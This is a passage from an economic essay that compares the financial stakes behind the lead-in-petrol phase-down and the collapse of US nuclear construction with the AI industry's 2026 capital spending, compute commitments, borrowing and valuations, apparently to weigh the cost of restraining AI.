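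The Reagan administration took office promising to reduce regulation, and the lead limits were an early target. In April 1981 the EPA announced that it would revise its planned standards for heavy trucks so that the trucks could keep using leaded petrol and would not need converters. Barnes noted that this might keep demand for additives at around 300 million pounds a year. In early 1982 the agency proposed easing the lead limits for small refiners and asked whether to relax them for all refiners.

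The additive makers and small refiners would have gained most. Large refiners had already spent money on replacing lead, so special treatment for small competitors would have put them at a disadvantage. Doctors and environmental groups also objected, and they had strong new evidence from a national survey, which had found that lead levels in Americans' blood fell in the late 1970s as refiners used less lead. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group, lists three attempts by the industry to reverse the phase-down, in 1978, 1982 and 1985.

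In October 1982 the EPA instead tightened the rules, limiting lead to 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, so total lead use would fall as leaded sales fell. The agency also began to phase out the special limits for small refiners.

### The EPA's 1985 study

Lead use fell more slowly than the EPA had expected, partly because drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars with catalytic converters. A 1983 survey found that this had happened in 15.5% of the cars that needed unleaded. Leaded petrol was only slightly cheaper to make, but filling stations charged much less for it. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) named fuel switching and engine tampering as a main reason for acting again.

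The new rule lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 gram in January 1986. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues analysed it for the agency in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985). To estimate the cost, they used a computer model of American refineries that calculated the cheapest way to make the fuels customers wanted. They ran the model under the old and new limits and took the difference between the two total costs. The model may have overstated how efficiently refineries ran, but this error would affect both totals and largely cancel out.

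The estimated cost was less than $100 million in the second half of 1985 and $608 million in 1986. It then declined to $441 million in 1992 because sales of leaded petrol were falling anyway. These costs and the benefits below are in 1983 dollars.

| Benefits and costs in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
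| Benefits without blood pressure | 1,924 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| All benefits | 7,821 |
| Refining cost | 608 |

The estimate for children covered only those whose blood lead would exceed 25 micrograms per decilitre without the rule, the level at which the Centers for Disease Control advised doctors to follow up. Schwartz and colleagues expected the rule to bring 172,000 children below that level in 1986. For each, they counted about $900 of medical care and $2,600 of extra schooling. They put no value on lasting damage to intelligence, or on any benefit to children already below the threshold.

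Excluding effects on blood pressure, the rule's benefits were about three times its cost. Savings on maintenance and fuel alone exceeded the cost by nearly $500 million, because lead and the chemicals added with it corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. The rule would therefore have been worth adopting even if lead had been harmless to health. Drivers had little reason to switch to unleaded petrol on their own, because the price gap at the pump was three to four times the difference in manufacturing cost.

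Including the benefits of lower blood pressure raised the rule's estimated benefits to about thirteen times its cost. Two new studies had found that men with more lead in their blood had higher blood pressure. Schwartz and colleagues combined this with earlier research on heart disease and estimated that the rule would prevent 5,160 deaths in 1986, counting only white men aged 40 to 59. They valued each death avoided at $1 million, so avoided deaths made up almost nine-tenths of the blood-pressure benefit. At $400,000 each, the lowest value in the EPA's guidelines, the total benefits would still have been nearly eight times the cost. The EPA justified the rule without the blood-pressure results because other scientists had not had time to examine them.

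The study's estimate of the cost to society excluded the additive makers' lost profits. The country gained more than $1 billion a year, by the study's figures, from restricting a product that was still worth a great deal to a few firms. The EPA reviewed 15 of its economic analyses and found that this study had led to the largest increase in net benefits, $6.7 billion, by recommending a much stricter standard.

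Schwartz and colleagues also considered enforcing the existing rules better. Inspecting every car that needed unleaded petrol would have cost about $650 million a year, more than it would have cost to remove most of the lead from petrol. Inspections also would not have affected the older cars that used leaded petrol legally.

The EPA did not ban lead completely because some older engines, including those in farm machinery, might need a little to protect their valves. *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, records the EPA's conclusion that 0.04 to 0.07 grams a gallon was enough to prevent damage. The 0.1-gram limit gave these engines a margin of safety, but it was low enough to leave the additive makers with almost no market.

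### How lead credits lowered the cost

From 1982 refiners could trade the right to use lead. For example, two refineries might each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol under a limit of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon, so each may use 5 million grams. The modern refinery can replace some of its lead with extra refining for 1 cent a gram, while the older one would have to spend 4 cents. The modern refinery uses only 3 million grams and sells the right to the other 2 million to the older one for 2 cents a gram. It spends $20,000 on extra refining and receives $40,000. The older refinery pays $40,000 and avoids $80,000 of refining costs. Together they save $60,000 and use the same 10 million grams of lead as they would have without the trade.

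In 1985 the EPA also let refiners save credits for later, which it called banking. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed in 1985 could use the difference in 1986 or 1987, or sell it. Banking was valuable because the limit was about to fall by four-fifths, and refiners had no time to build much new equipment before then. Schwartz and colleagues forecast that banking would save about $200 million over the three years, roughly a sixth of the cost of the rule, without increasing total lead use.

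Credits also changed which firms gained from the rule. Refiners with modern equipment could now earn money from a strict limit by selling credits, while small refiners could buy them and take longer to comply. The additive makers gained nothing, because trading shifted lead use between refineries without increasing the total amount refineries bought.

### Sales abroad

American limits did not apply to exports. Ethyl told its shareholders in 1973 that growing foreign markets would soften the effect of the new rules, and for years its European sales did. Some oil companies also had a stake in this trade, since five of the largest refiners that bought additives in America owned Octel, the British producer.

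As more countries restricted lead, fewer companies shared the remaining business. Ethyl closed its last lead plant, in Canada, in 1993. According to the FTC, Ethyl agreed to stop making the additive, and Octel agreed to supply it with lead compounds to sell. The FTC objected to the terms, and Octel agreed to change those on price and volume. Ethyl could still earn money from lead without owning a plant.

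These sales still mattered to Ethyl almost thirty years after the first American limits on lead in petrol. In the second quarter of 2002, Ethyl's earnings from continuing operations fell by 73%. Lubes'n'Greases' *Ethyl Reports Lower Earnings, Reduced Debt* attributed this to a fall in earnings from lead that outweighed a 26% rise in operating profit from the company's other petroleum additives.

More than a hundred countries still used leaded petrol at that time, and many of them were poor and had weak regulators. Octel, by then renamed Innospec, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep selling the additive. Algeria used up its last stocks in July 2021, almost a century after the deaths at Bayway.

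## Counting the early nuclear power stake

By early 1985 American utilities had invested $125 billion in nuclear power and expected to spend another $140 billion before the end of the decade, according to *Nuclear Follies*, a Forbes cover story (Cook, 1985). FAIR, a group that monitors press coverage, later quoted the story as calling the programme "the largest managerial disaster in business history". No maker of CFCs or lead additives had nearly as much capital in place. That makes nuclear power the closest of the three older industries to AI, where firms are also spending heavily on data centres before the revenue arrives.

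The $125 billion is a cumulative total, and much of it paid for plants that worked. By the end of 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had licensed 110 plants, which supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, according to the GAO.

The annual figure is much smaller. American power stations generated about 2,400 billion kilowatt-hours in 1984, and customers paid around 6 cents for each. Reactors supplied about 14% of the total, so nuclear electricity sold for roughly $20 billion a year. That $20 billion is about 25 times American CFC sales, though it overstates what the plants earned because the price also covered the cost of power lines.

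### Orders and cancellations

The reactor makers General Electric and Westinghouse took the first losses, because they built 21 early plants at fixed prices and handed them over ready to run. Cook cites one estimate that these plants cost as much as $800 million more than the makers had intended. For later plants, suppliers and builders worked under contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fee, which passed the risk of overruns to the utilities. The utilities expected state regulators to let them recover the money from customers.

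Utilities accepted these terms because demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for four decades, so they had to double their capacity every ten years. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, counts the reactors that utilities ordered and those they cancelled. It excludes plants that a utility had only announced, because an announcement did not commit the utility to spending anything.

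| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Capacity cancelled (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 | 13 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 | 41 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 55 |
| Total | 251 | 100 | 110 |

By the end of 1982, US utilities had cancelled 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. Annual orders fell from 41 reactors in 1973 to 4 in 1975, and more than half of the cancellations came before the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that no plant then operating or under active construction had been ordered after 1974. Utilities had therefore cancelled or stopped work on all 13 reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978.

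A count of cancelled reactors overstates the capital lost, because builders had started work on only 18 of the 100. For 29 of the 100, the utility had not applied for a construction permit.

### Federal support and the liability cap

The private investment depended on public money. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid most of the cost of the first commercial plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. According to *Nuclear Power* in Invention & Technology, the commission also offered utilities financial help and research support for other early reactors, but they responded cautiously because coal and hydroelectric plants already served them well.

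The physicist and energy analyst Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, put federal subsidies for it at more than $75 billion in 1983 dollars, with at least $10 billion more being added each year (Lovins 1985, *Nuclear Follies*, a letter replying to Cook). He gave no breakdown. Any such total depends on how much reactor research is counted as civilian, since the first commercial designs grew out of work for the navy. If the figure is roughly right, taxpayers' stake was more than half the size of the utilities'.

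The government also capped owners' liability to the public after an accident at $560 million, through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress later required every owner of a private reactor to contribute $5 million per reactor toward this cost if any one of those reactors had an accident, according to Resources' *High costs lower demand plague US nuclear industry*. Utilities had 83 licensed plants in early 1983, so full contributions would have totalled about $415 million, less than the cost of a single new plant at the time.

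The cap lowered the cost of owning a reactor without appearing in anyone's revenue or capital figures. But it covered only claims by other people, so owners still bore the risk of losing the plant. Eric Van Loon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said in Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* that Three Mile Island had shown how "a $2 billion investment could disintegrate in 30 seconds".

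### How much the cancelled plants cost

Utilities spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors they had cancelled by the end of 1982, nearly 7% of their spending on building power plants over those years. Six reactors belonging to public agencies accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion.

IEER, a research institute critical of nuclear power, gives a much larger figure of $44.4 billion for 121 reactors cancelled after 1974. Part of the gap is inflation, because IEER's figure is in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 35% between 1982 and 1990, so the $10 billion becomes roughly $13.5 billion. Most of the rest probably comes from plants that utilities abandoned after 1982, when construction was further along. The Energy Information Administration expected up to 18 more cancellations at a cost of as much as $8.1 billion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial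 Nuclear Power Reactors* shows that two of the plants it had named, Cherokee 1 and Clinton 2, were cancelled within the year. But the Energy Information Administration did not foresee some of the most expensive failures. Zimmer in Ohio had a budget of $1.7 billion when its owners abandoned it as a nuclear plant in 1984, and a reactor at Midland in Michigan was 85% complete.

Zimmer's owners stopped building the plant because finishing it would have cost another $1.4 billion, with no assurance that the NRC would accept the quality of the work. They could not recover the money already spent, so by stopping they gave up only the value of the electricity minus the cost of completion. For many plants in the early 1980s, that difference was small or negative.

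### Who paid

When a private utility cancelled a plant, state regulators decided how much of the loss it could add to electricity bills. The Energy Information Administration examined 21 cancelled projects on which regulators had ruled. For 16 of them, at least one commission chose a compromise in which the utility could usually collect what it had spent in equal instalments, most often over ten years, but could not charge interest on the unpaid balance.

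Suppose a utility loses $100 million and collects $10 million a year for ten years. If its investors could earn 10% elsewhere, those instalments are worth only $61 million at the start, so the investors lose $39 million. The utility could also deduct its spending on the plant from its taxable income immediately, passing some of the loss to the government. Allowing for taxes in more detail, the study estimated that investors would bear about 28% of a typical loss, customers 30% and taxpayers 43%.

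Among other states, New York let utilities recover all their losses, while Oregon and Ohio let them recover nothing for some plants. Cook points out that a utility in a state with a strict rule had a strong reason to keep building, because it could charge customers only for a plant that ran. The tax deduction, by contrast, made it cheaper to stop.

Some shareholders risked heavy losses. Public Service of New Hampshire, where unfinished nuclear projects made up 78% of net plant, went bankrupt in 1988. It was one of at least six large utilities that Cook considered in serious danger of bankruptcy. Regulators and customers kept others out of bankruptcy. New York's commission raised rates to save the Long Island Lighting Company, and a group of industrial customers in Michigan supported a rate increase for Consumers Power, the owner of Midland.

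The largest single failure, which at first involved no shareholders, was that of the Washington Public Power Supply System. This public agency set out to build five reactors for utilities in the Pacific Northwest and borrowed the money by selling bonds. The expected cost rose from about $4 billion to more than $24 billion. In November 1981 Washington's voters passed a measure giving them a say over further borrowing, although a federal court later struck it down. In January 1982 the agency cancelled units 4 and 5, which were 25% and 17% complete. Power Magazine attributes the decision to the agency's failure to sell enough bonds.

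Eighty-eight local utilities had promised to repay the debt on the two units whether or not they produced electricity. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the legal power to make that promise. The agency then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest US municipal default up to that time. Bondholders sued and, after years of litigation, recovered about $750 million, or a third of what they had lent.

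The agency also stopped work on unit 1, which was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion. But the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sold electricity throughout the region, backed the bonds for that unit, so its customers kept paying for a reactor that never ran. This loss was almost the same size as the one from the default, but it fell on local households and businesses rather than on investors across the country. Three months before the default, the Energy Information Administration had assumed that customers of public utilities would have to bear the whole cost of cancelled plants, because a default could ruin a utility's ability to borrow.

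### Whether anyone curbed nuclear power

Nuclear power is a precedent for restraint only if somebody restrained it. On one account, protesters and regulators made reactors unaffordable. On another, utilities stopped building them because they had misjudged demand and could not control their costs.

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons that utilities or regulators gave for cancelling each of the 100 reactors. They cited slower growth in demand for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, regulation for 38 and cheaper alternatives for 18. State authorities refused permission for six. Most cancellations had more than one reason, and regulation was never the only one.

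These answers probably understate bad management. A regulator could refuse to let a utility recover money it had spent imprudently, so, as Cook explains, managers could not safely admit mistakes. None of the study's five main categories is mismanagement, yet Cook describes a reactor that contractors installed backwards and a control panel that caught fire when too many of its warning lights came on.

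Slower growth in demand best explains the timing of the cancellations. Until 1973 most regional forecasts had peak demand growing by 7% a year or more. The oil embargo of that year raised electricity prices and slowed the economy, and by 1982 the forecasts had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2%. At 3% growth, a utility needs to double its capacity every 24 years, compared with every ten at 7%. But slower growth affected coal, oil and gas plants too, and utilities cancelled only 23 gigawatts of those between 1972 and 1982, about a fifth of the nuclear total. Nuclear plants were more vulnerable because they took longer to build and cost 30% to 100% more than coal plants.

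Delay and high interest rates each made the other more expensive. Utilities added interest during construction to the cost of a plant, and that interest compounded. New medium-grade utility bonds paid 4.7% in 1965 and 13.4% in 1980, while average construction times doubled from 6 years to 12. The table shows the final cost of a hypothetical plant that needs $1.2 billion of labour and materials, paid for in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction.

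| Interest rate | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.36 billion | $1.59 billion |
| 13% | $1.66 billion | $2.57 billion |

Delay alone adds $230 million to the cheapest case and higher interest alone adds $300 million, but together they add $1.2 billion. Safety rules that would have been affordable in 1965 could therefore ruin a project in 1980. More than half of the increase comes from the combination of delay and higher interest, so any division of blame between regulators and financial markets is partly arbitrary.

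Estimates of how much regulation added to construction costs vary widely. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, states that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. The summary draws on work by Peter Lang, who found in 2017 that reactor costs fell in the usual way, by a steady fraction with each doubling of total capacity, until about 1970 and then rose. On this view, regulation and protest had a lasting effect because fewer plants meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

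Cook's figures are hard to reconcile with such a large effect. Among plants that had not entered service by the start of 1984, all under the same federal regulator, costs ranged from $932 a kilowatt for Duke Power's McGuire 2 to $5,192 for Long Island Lighting's Shoreham. Florida Power & Light finished St. Lucie 2 in six years for $1,795 a kilowatt, despite a hurricane and the new rules that followed Three Mile Island. Comparing plants cannot reveal a cost that regulation imposed on all of them, so Cook has not shown that the effect was small. But a well-run company could evidently still build a reactor at a tolerable price.

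The 1979 accident made regulation stricter. The NRC issued no operating licences for ten months, and it adopted hundreds of new safety requirements between 1978 and 1983. Some utilities had to tear out parts of nearly finished plants. But costs were already rising before the accident. Zimmer's budget had grown from $240 million in 1969 to $500 million by 1975, and Cook reports that nuclear costs were rising faster than those of the construction industry as a whole.

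The fall in orders between 1973 and 1975 therefore looks mainly like a commercial decision. Regulation and public opposition mattered more to the plants already under way and to the long period without orders that followed. Some limits were plainly political, such as California's 1976 law barring new nuclear plants until the federal government had settled what to do with the waste. That law helped end two projects totalling four reactors.

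### France

France faced the same oil shock and chose to build faster. Its state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered reactors in large series of similar designs, and the national government backed its debts. It did not need dozens of state commissions to let it recover the cost. In 1985 Cook expected nuclear plants to provide 55% of French electricity by 1990, but the actual share was about three-quarters. He estimated that power from the newest French plant cost under 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with a projected 18 cents from Nine Mile Point in New York.

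Lovins thought the French success was an illusion. He argued that the programme accounted for a fifth of the country's large foreign debt and had pushed the utility into a financial crisis. He also noted that nuclear power was failing in West Germany and Canada, where he thought regulation was not to blame. Lang's figures partly support him, because French costs also rose after about 1970, though much more gradually than American ones.

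Even so, French reactors went on running, and the government could carry debts that would have bankrupted an American utility. Political opposition had some effect in France too, where President François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after years of local protest. The comparison suggests that the size of an investment mattered less than who backed it.

### Finished plants that never ran

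Austria offers a cleaner test because voters there rejected a plant that was ready to start. Publicly owned utilities had built a reactor of about 700 megawatts at Zwentendorf on the Danube for several hundred million dollars. On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted against starting it by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. The owners kept the plant in working order in the hope of a reversal until they gave up in 1985.

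The vote was partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who favoured the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. Still, the money already spent and the support of the government and the utilities were not enough to save the plant.

Because the plant was already paid for, Austria lost only the difference in cost between running the reactor and getting electricity some other way. If the plant had run 70% of the time, it would have produced about 4.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If replacement power had cost 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the country would have lost about $85 million a year. Austria had plenty of hydroelectric power, and utilities later built a coal plant nearby.

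Some plants were also abandoned after larger sums had been spent on them. The Philippines completed a reactor at Bataan for more than $2.3 billion, or 7% to 8% of the country's annual output in 1986. After the Chernobyl disaster that year, President Corazon Aquino's new government decided not to start it, and the country went on repaying the debt for two decades. At Shoreham on Long Island, which cost more than $5 billion, local officials refused to take part in evacuation plans. The state and the utility agreed in 1989 to close the plant, which had never run commercially, and customers paid for most of it through higher bills.

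### The value nobody could collect

The AI Impacts case study of nuclear power is part of its technological temptations project. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, from the same project, estimates that forgoing nuclear power cost some countries $1 billion to $10 billion a year, as well as 1,000 to 10,000 lives, since reactors would have replaced dirtier sources of electricity. Its examples run from a plant at Bodega Bay, California, cancelled in 1964, to Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors. Korzekwa's summary of the project gives a figure of "tens of billions" a year in some cases, so the estimate is good only to within about a factor of ten.

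The lives that nuclear power would have saved may be worth more than the money. At the $3 million the EPA assigned to each avoided death in its CFC study, they come to $3 billion to $30 billion a year. But utilities could not have charged people for breathing cleaner air, which is the main reason AI Impacts treats its cases as only qualified evidence. Korzekwa adds that regulators had an incentive to be restrictive, since the public would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for cheap and clean electricity.

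Utilities could have captured some of the value. Korzekwa estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, but this assumes reactors could be built at a price American builders had stopped achieving by the 1980s. At the prices they faced, most utilities had little to gain from new plants and fought much harder to recover the money they had already spent.

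## Counting the AI stake at the end of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Anthropic has promised to pay about $900 billion for computing over roughly two decades. In early December investors valued the company at $1.6 trillion or $2.2 trillion, depending on which shares they counted. Adding these sums would greatly overstate the stake, because AI firms buy from, lend to and own parts of one another, so the same dollar often appears in several companies' accounts.

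### Capital expenditure

The total for the four companies comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the spending figures they give investors each quarter. In late October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (which owns Google) $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Their combined forecast in January was $80–90 billion lower.

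*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft, taken from the companies' own announcements. The guidance also fits what the four companies have already spent. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so to meet the guidance they would need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last three months of the year, about as much as in the previous three.

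The market research firm TrendForce expects nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are the four companies Fitzgerald counted, plus Oracle and four Chinese firms (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). If TrendForce and Fitzgerald measured the first four in the same way, the other five account for $217–237 billion of the 2026 total.

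Leases complicate the count of AI spending. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. Amazon's $220 billion is cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald includes finance leases in its quarterly total. Other deals keep a building out of the tenant's figures until it opens. Meta is paying for a fifth of a group of data centres in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will start renting them in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are paying the other $33 billion or so, which a count of Meta's own spending would miss.

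The totals also include spending on things other than AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. The remaining third went to the rest of the company, including shops and deliveries. Even the cloud spending is not all for AI, since the same business hosts ordinary websites and databases.

Some large AI spenders are missing from both lists. SpaceX, the rocket company, also rents out AI computing and is one of the six American firms that the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings follows. Anthropic adds very little to any count of capital expenditure because it rents nearly everything it uses, so the capital spending behind its computing appears in other firms' accounts. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, an amount Microsoft now spends in a day (Global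 Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital expenditure over their whole history at more than $2 trillion, but this overstates the capital now in place because many of the servers are obsolete. Alphabet spends about 65% of its computing infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. A ban that left the buildings usable for other work would therefore strand mainly the chips, which would have lost most of their value within a few years anyway.

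The spending is still rising. Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion unless there is a serious effort to slow the industry down.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had to publish its contracts for its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Its first filing, on 26 October, did not give a combined total, so readers added up the parts themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, arrived at $542–567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrived at roughly $800 billion. A week later the company gave a total of $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and on 10 November it raised this to $900.9 billion.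 Much of the difference between the October and November figures came from which contracts people had counted, rather than from new contracts.

The payments are spread over many years. The dates below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and the yearly averages follow from them.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
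| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic has agreed to pay 9% interest on one large loan. Discounted at that rate, and assuming payments are spread evenly within each period, the $900.9 billion is worth about $550 billion today. The discounted figure is better for comparison with a valuation, which already accounts for the delay before money arrives.

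Anthropic cannot meet these commitments from its present sales. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. The first year's payments would take 87% of that, and the average annual payment from late 2027 would exceed it. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand were lower than expected.

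Some of the commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). But it pays only as the suppliers deliver, so if a supplier never opened a data centre, Anthropic would owe no rent on it and the supplier would bear the loss. Its deals with SpaceX, by contrast, are for "up to" $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, so that sum is a maximum.

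Alphabet's commitments are larger than Anthropic's. At the end of September it had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, and owed another $152 billion on leases that had not yet started and similar obligations. The two companies' commitments overlap, because Alphabet needs some of those supplies to provide the computing that Anthropic has ordered.

### How one dollar becomes several

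Anthropic's promise to pay Google $121.3 billion counts as a commitment for Anthropic and as part of the order book for Google's cloud business. Google then orders chips and buildings to provide the service, and those orders are commitments for Google and part of its suppliers' order books. When the equipment arrives, its cost becomes capital expenditure for Google and revenue for the suppliers.

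A hypothetical project shows how much counting the same money more than once can inflate a total. A laboratory agrees to pay a cloud company $100 million over five years. The cloud company buys $60 million of servers from a chip maker and borrows $40 million of that from a bank. Journalists could then report a $100 million commitment, a $100 million order book, $60 million of capital expenditure, $60 million of chip sales and a $40 million loan. These add up to $360 million, but the laboratory pays only $100 million and the equipment costs $60 million.

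The cloud company and the chip maker could lose far less than $360 million. Suppose the cloud company would spend another $20 million on electricity and staff, leaving it a profit of $20 million, and the chip maker can build the servers for $25 million, leaving it a profit of $35 million. If a rule cancelled the project before anyone had spent anything, the two firms would lose $55 million of profit. If the rule came after the cloud company had paid for the servers and nobody else wanted them, the chip maker would lose nothing and the cloud company would lose $80 million, which is the expected rent minus the running costs it no longer had to pay. The laboratory would also lose whatever it had expected to earn by using the servers.

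Measuring the stake at only one point in the chain avoids double counting. Capital expenditure works for questions about physical assets, provided it covers the firms that own them. The laboratories' commitments are better suited to estimating how much AI must earn to pay for what the industry is building.

The suppliers also help their customers pay. Anthropic may receive up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom would lend its share through notes that cover Anthropic's rent on chips, with the 9% interest added to the debt rather than paid in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

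Several suppliers also bought shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC were among the investors in a separate $26 billion sale alongside the listing. Their money can come back to them as payment for chips and computing, which critics call circular financing. This makes the industry's headline totals larger than the money coming in from outside, but it also gives the suppliers more to lose. If Anthropic could not pay, for example, Broadcom might lose a customer, a loan and an investment.

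Revenue can overlap in the same way. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by the cloud companies, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Adding the cloud companies' AI billings to Anthropic's revenue therefore risks counting those sales twice.

### Borrowing

Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for data centres out of their own profits. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $209 billion for the four companies in the year to September 2025. It fell to $62 billion the following year, and in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in. S&P expects all six of the firms it follows to spend more than they take in in both 2026 and 2027, and expects no recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power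 past $1,3trn by 2027*).

Borrowing fills much of the gap. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). These bonds give a new group of people a stake in AI, but the money raised pays for capital expenditure, so a count of the assets already includes what it bought.

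Bond totals leave out some of the borrowing. A technology company and its partners can set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which borrows money, builds a data centre and rents it to the technology company. The loan then may not appear among the technology company's own debts. To reassure lenders, the technology company sometimes promises to pay the difference if the building is worth less than expected when the lease ends. S&P warns that such promises make it harder to judge how much a firm owes.

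In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. The Bank was concerned that AI might earn less than investors expect, but a strict limit on AI could cause the same losses. The warning is a reason to count debt carefully, but it does not show that restraint would cause a financial crisis. Whether it did would depend on how much the lenders themselves had borrowed and how quickly the limit took effect.

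### What investors think the companies are worth

In November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Some newspapers reported that this valued the company at about $1.0 trillion, and others at $1.4 trillion. Both figures were correct at $78 a share. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the lower figure covered the 13.09 billion shares that would exist after the sale. The higher figure, which analysts call the fully diluted value, also included options, restricted shares and other rights that could turn into shares later, bringing the count to about 18 billion.

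The choice of share count still matters even though the company now has a market price. The table applies the same two counts, 13.09 billion and 18 billion shares, to five share prices.

| Price per share | Existing shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range | $0.92 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| $78, top of the range | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83, final offer price | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
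| $73.85, low on 25 November | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| $121.04, close on 3 December | $1.58 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The price fell by a third within a week, then reached a new high. On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion. The share prices in the two reports differed by less than 3%, so almost all of the gap came from different share counts.

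The value of existing shares is better for comparing the company with other listed companies, because financial media usually calculate their values that way. The fully diluted value includes more of the claims on the company, such as those held by staff. But it overstates those claims somewhat, because people with options normally have to pay for their shares.

Between the low of 25 November and the close on 3 December, Anthropic's existing shares gained about $600 billion in value, more than seven times its annualised revenue. Its business could hardly have changed that much in six trading days. Part of the reason for the gain, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), is that few shares were available to trade. The company had sold about 980 million shares in the offering, or 7% of the total. A valuation multiplies the price of the traded shares by the total number of shares, but the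 owners of the other 93% could not all have sold at that price.

Other valuations include businesses besides AI. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in one day in late October, which erased $500 billion of its value and left the company worth around $3.4 trillion. Google Search brought in $63 billion in that quarter, nearly four times Anthropic's entire revenue. The shares fell partly because investors feared that AI would take business away from search. A limit on AI might therefore protect part of Alphabet's value while destroying another part.

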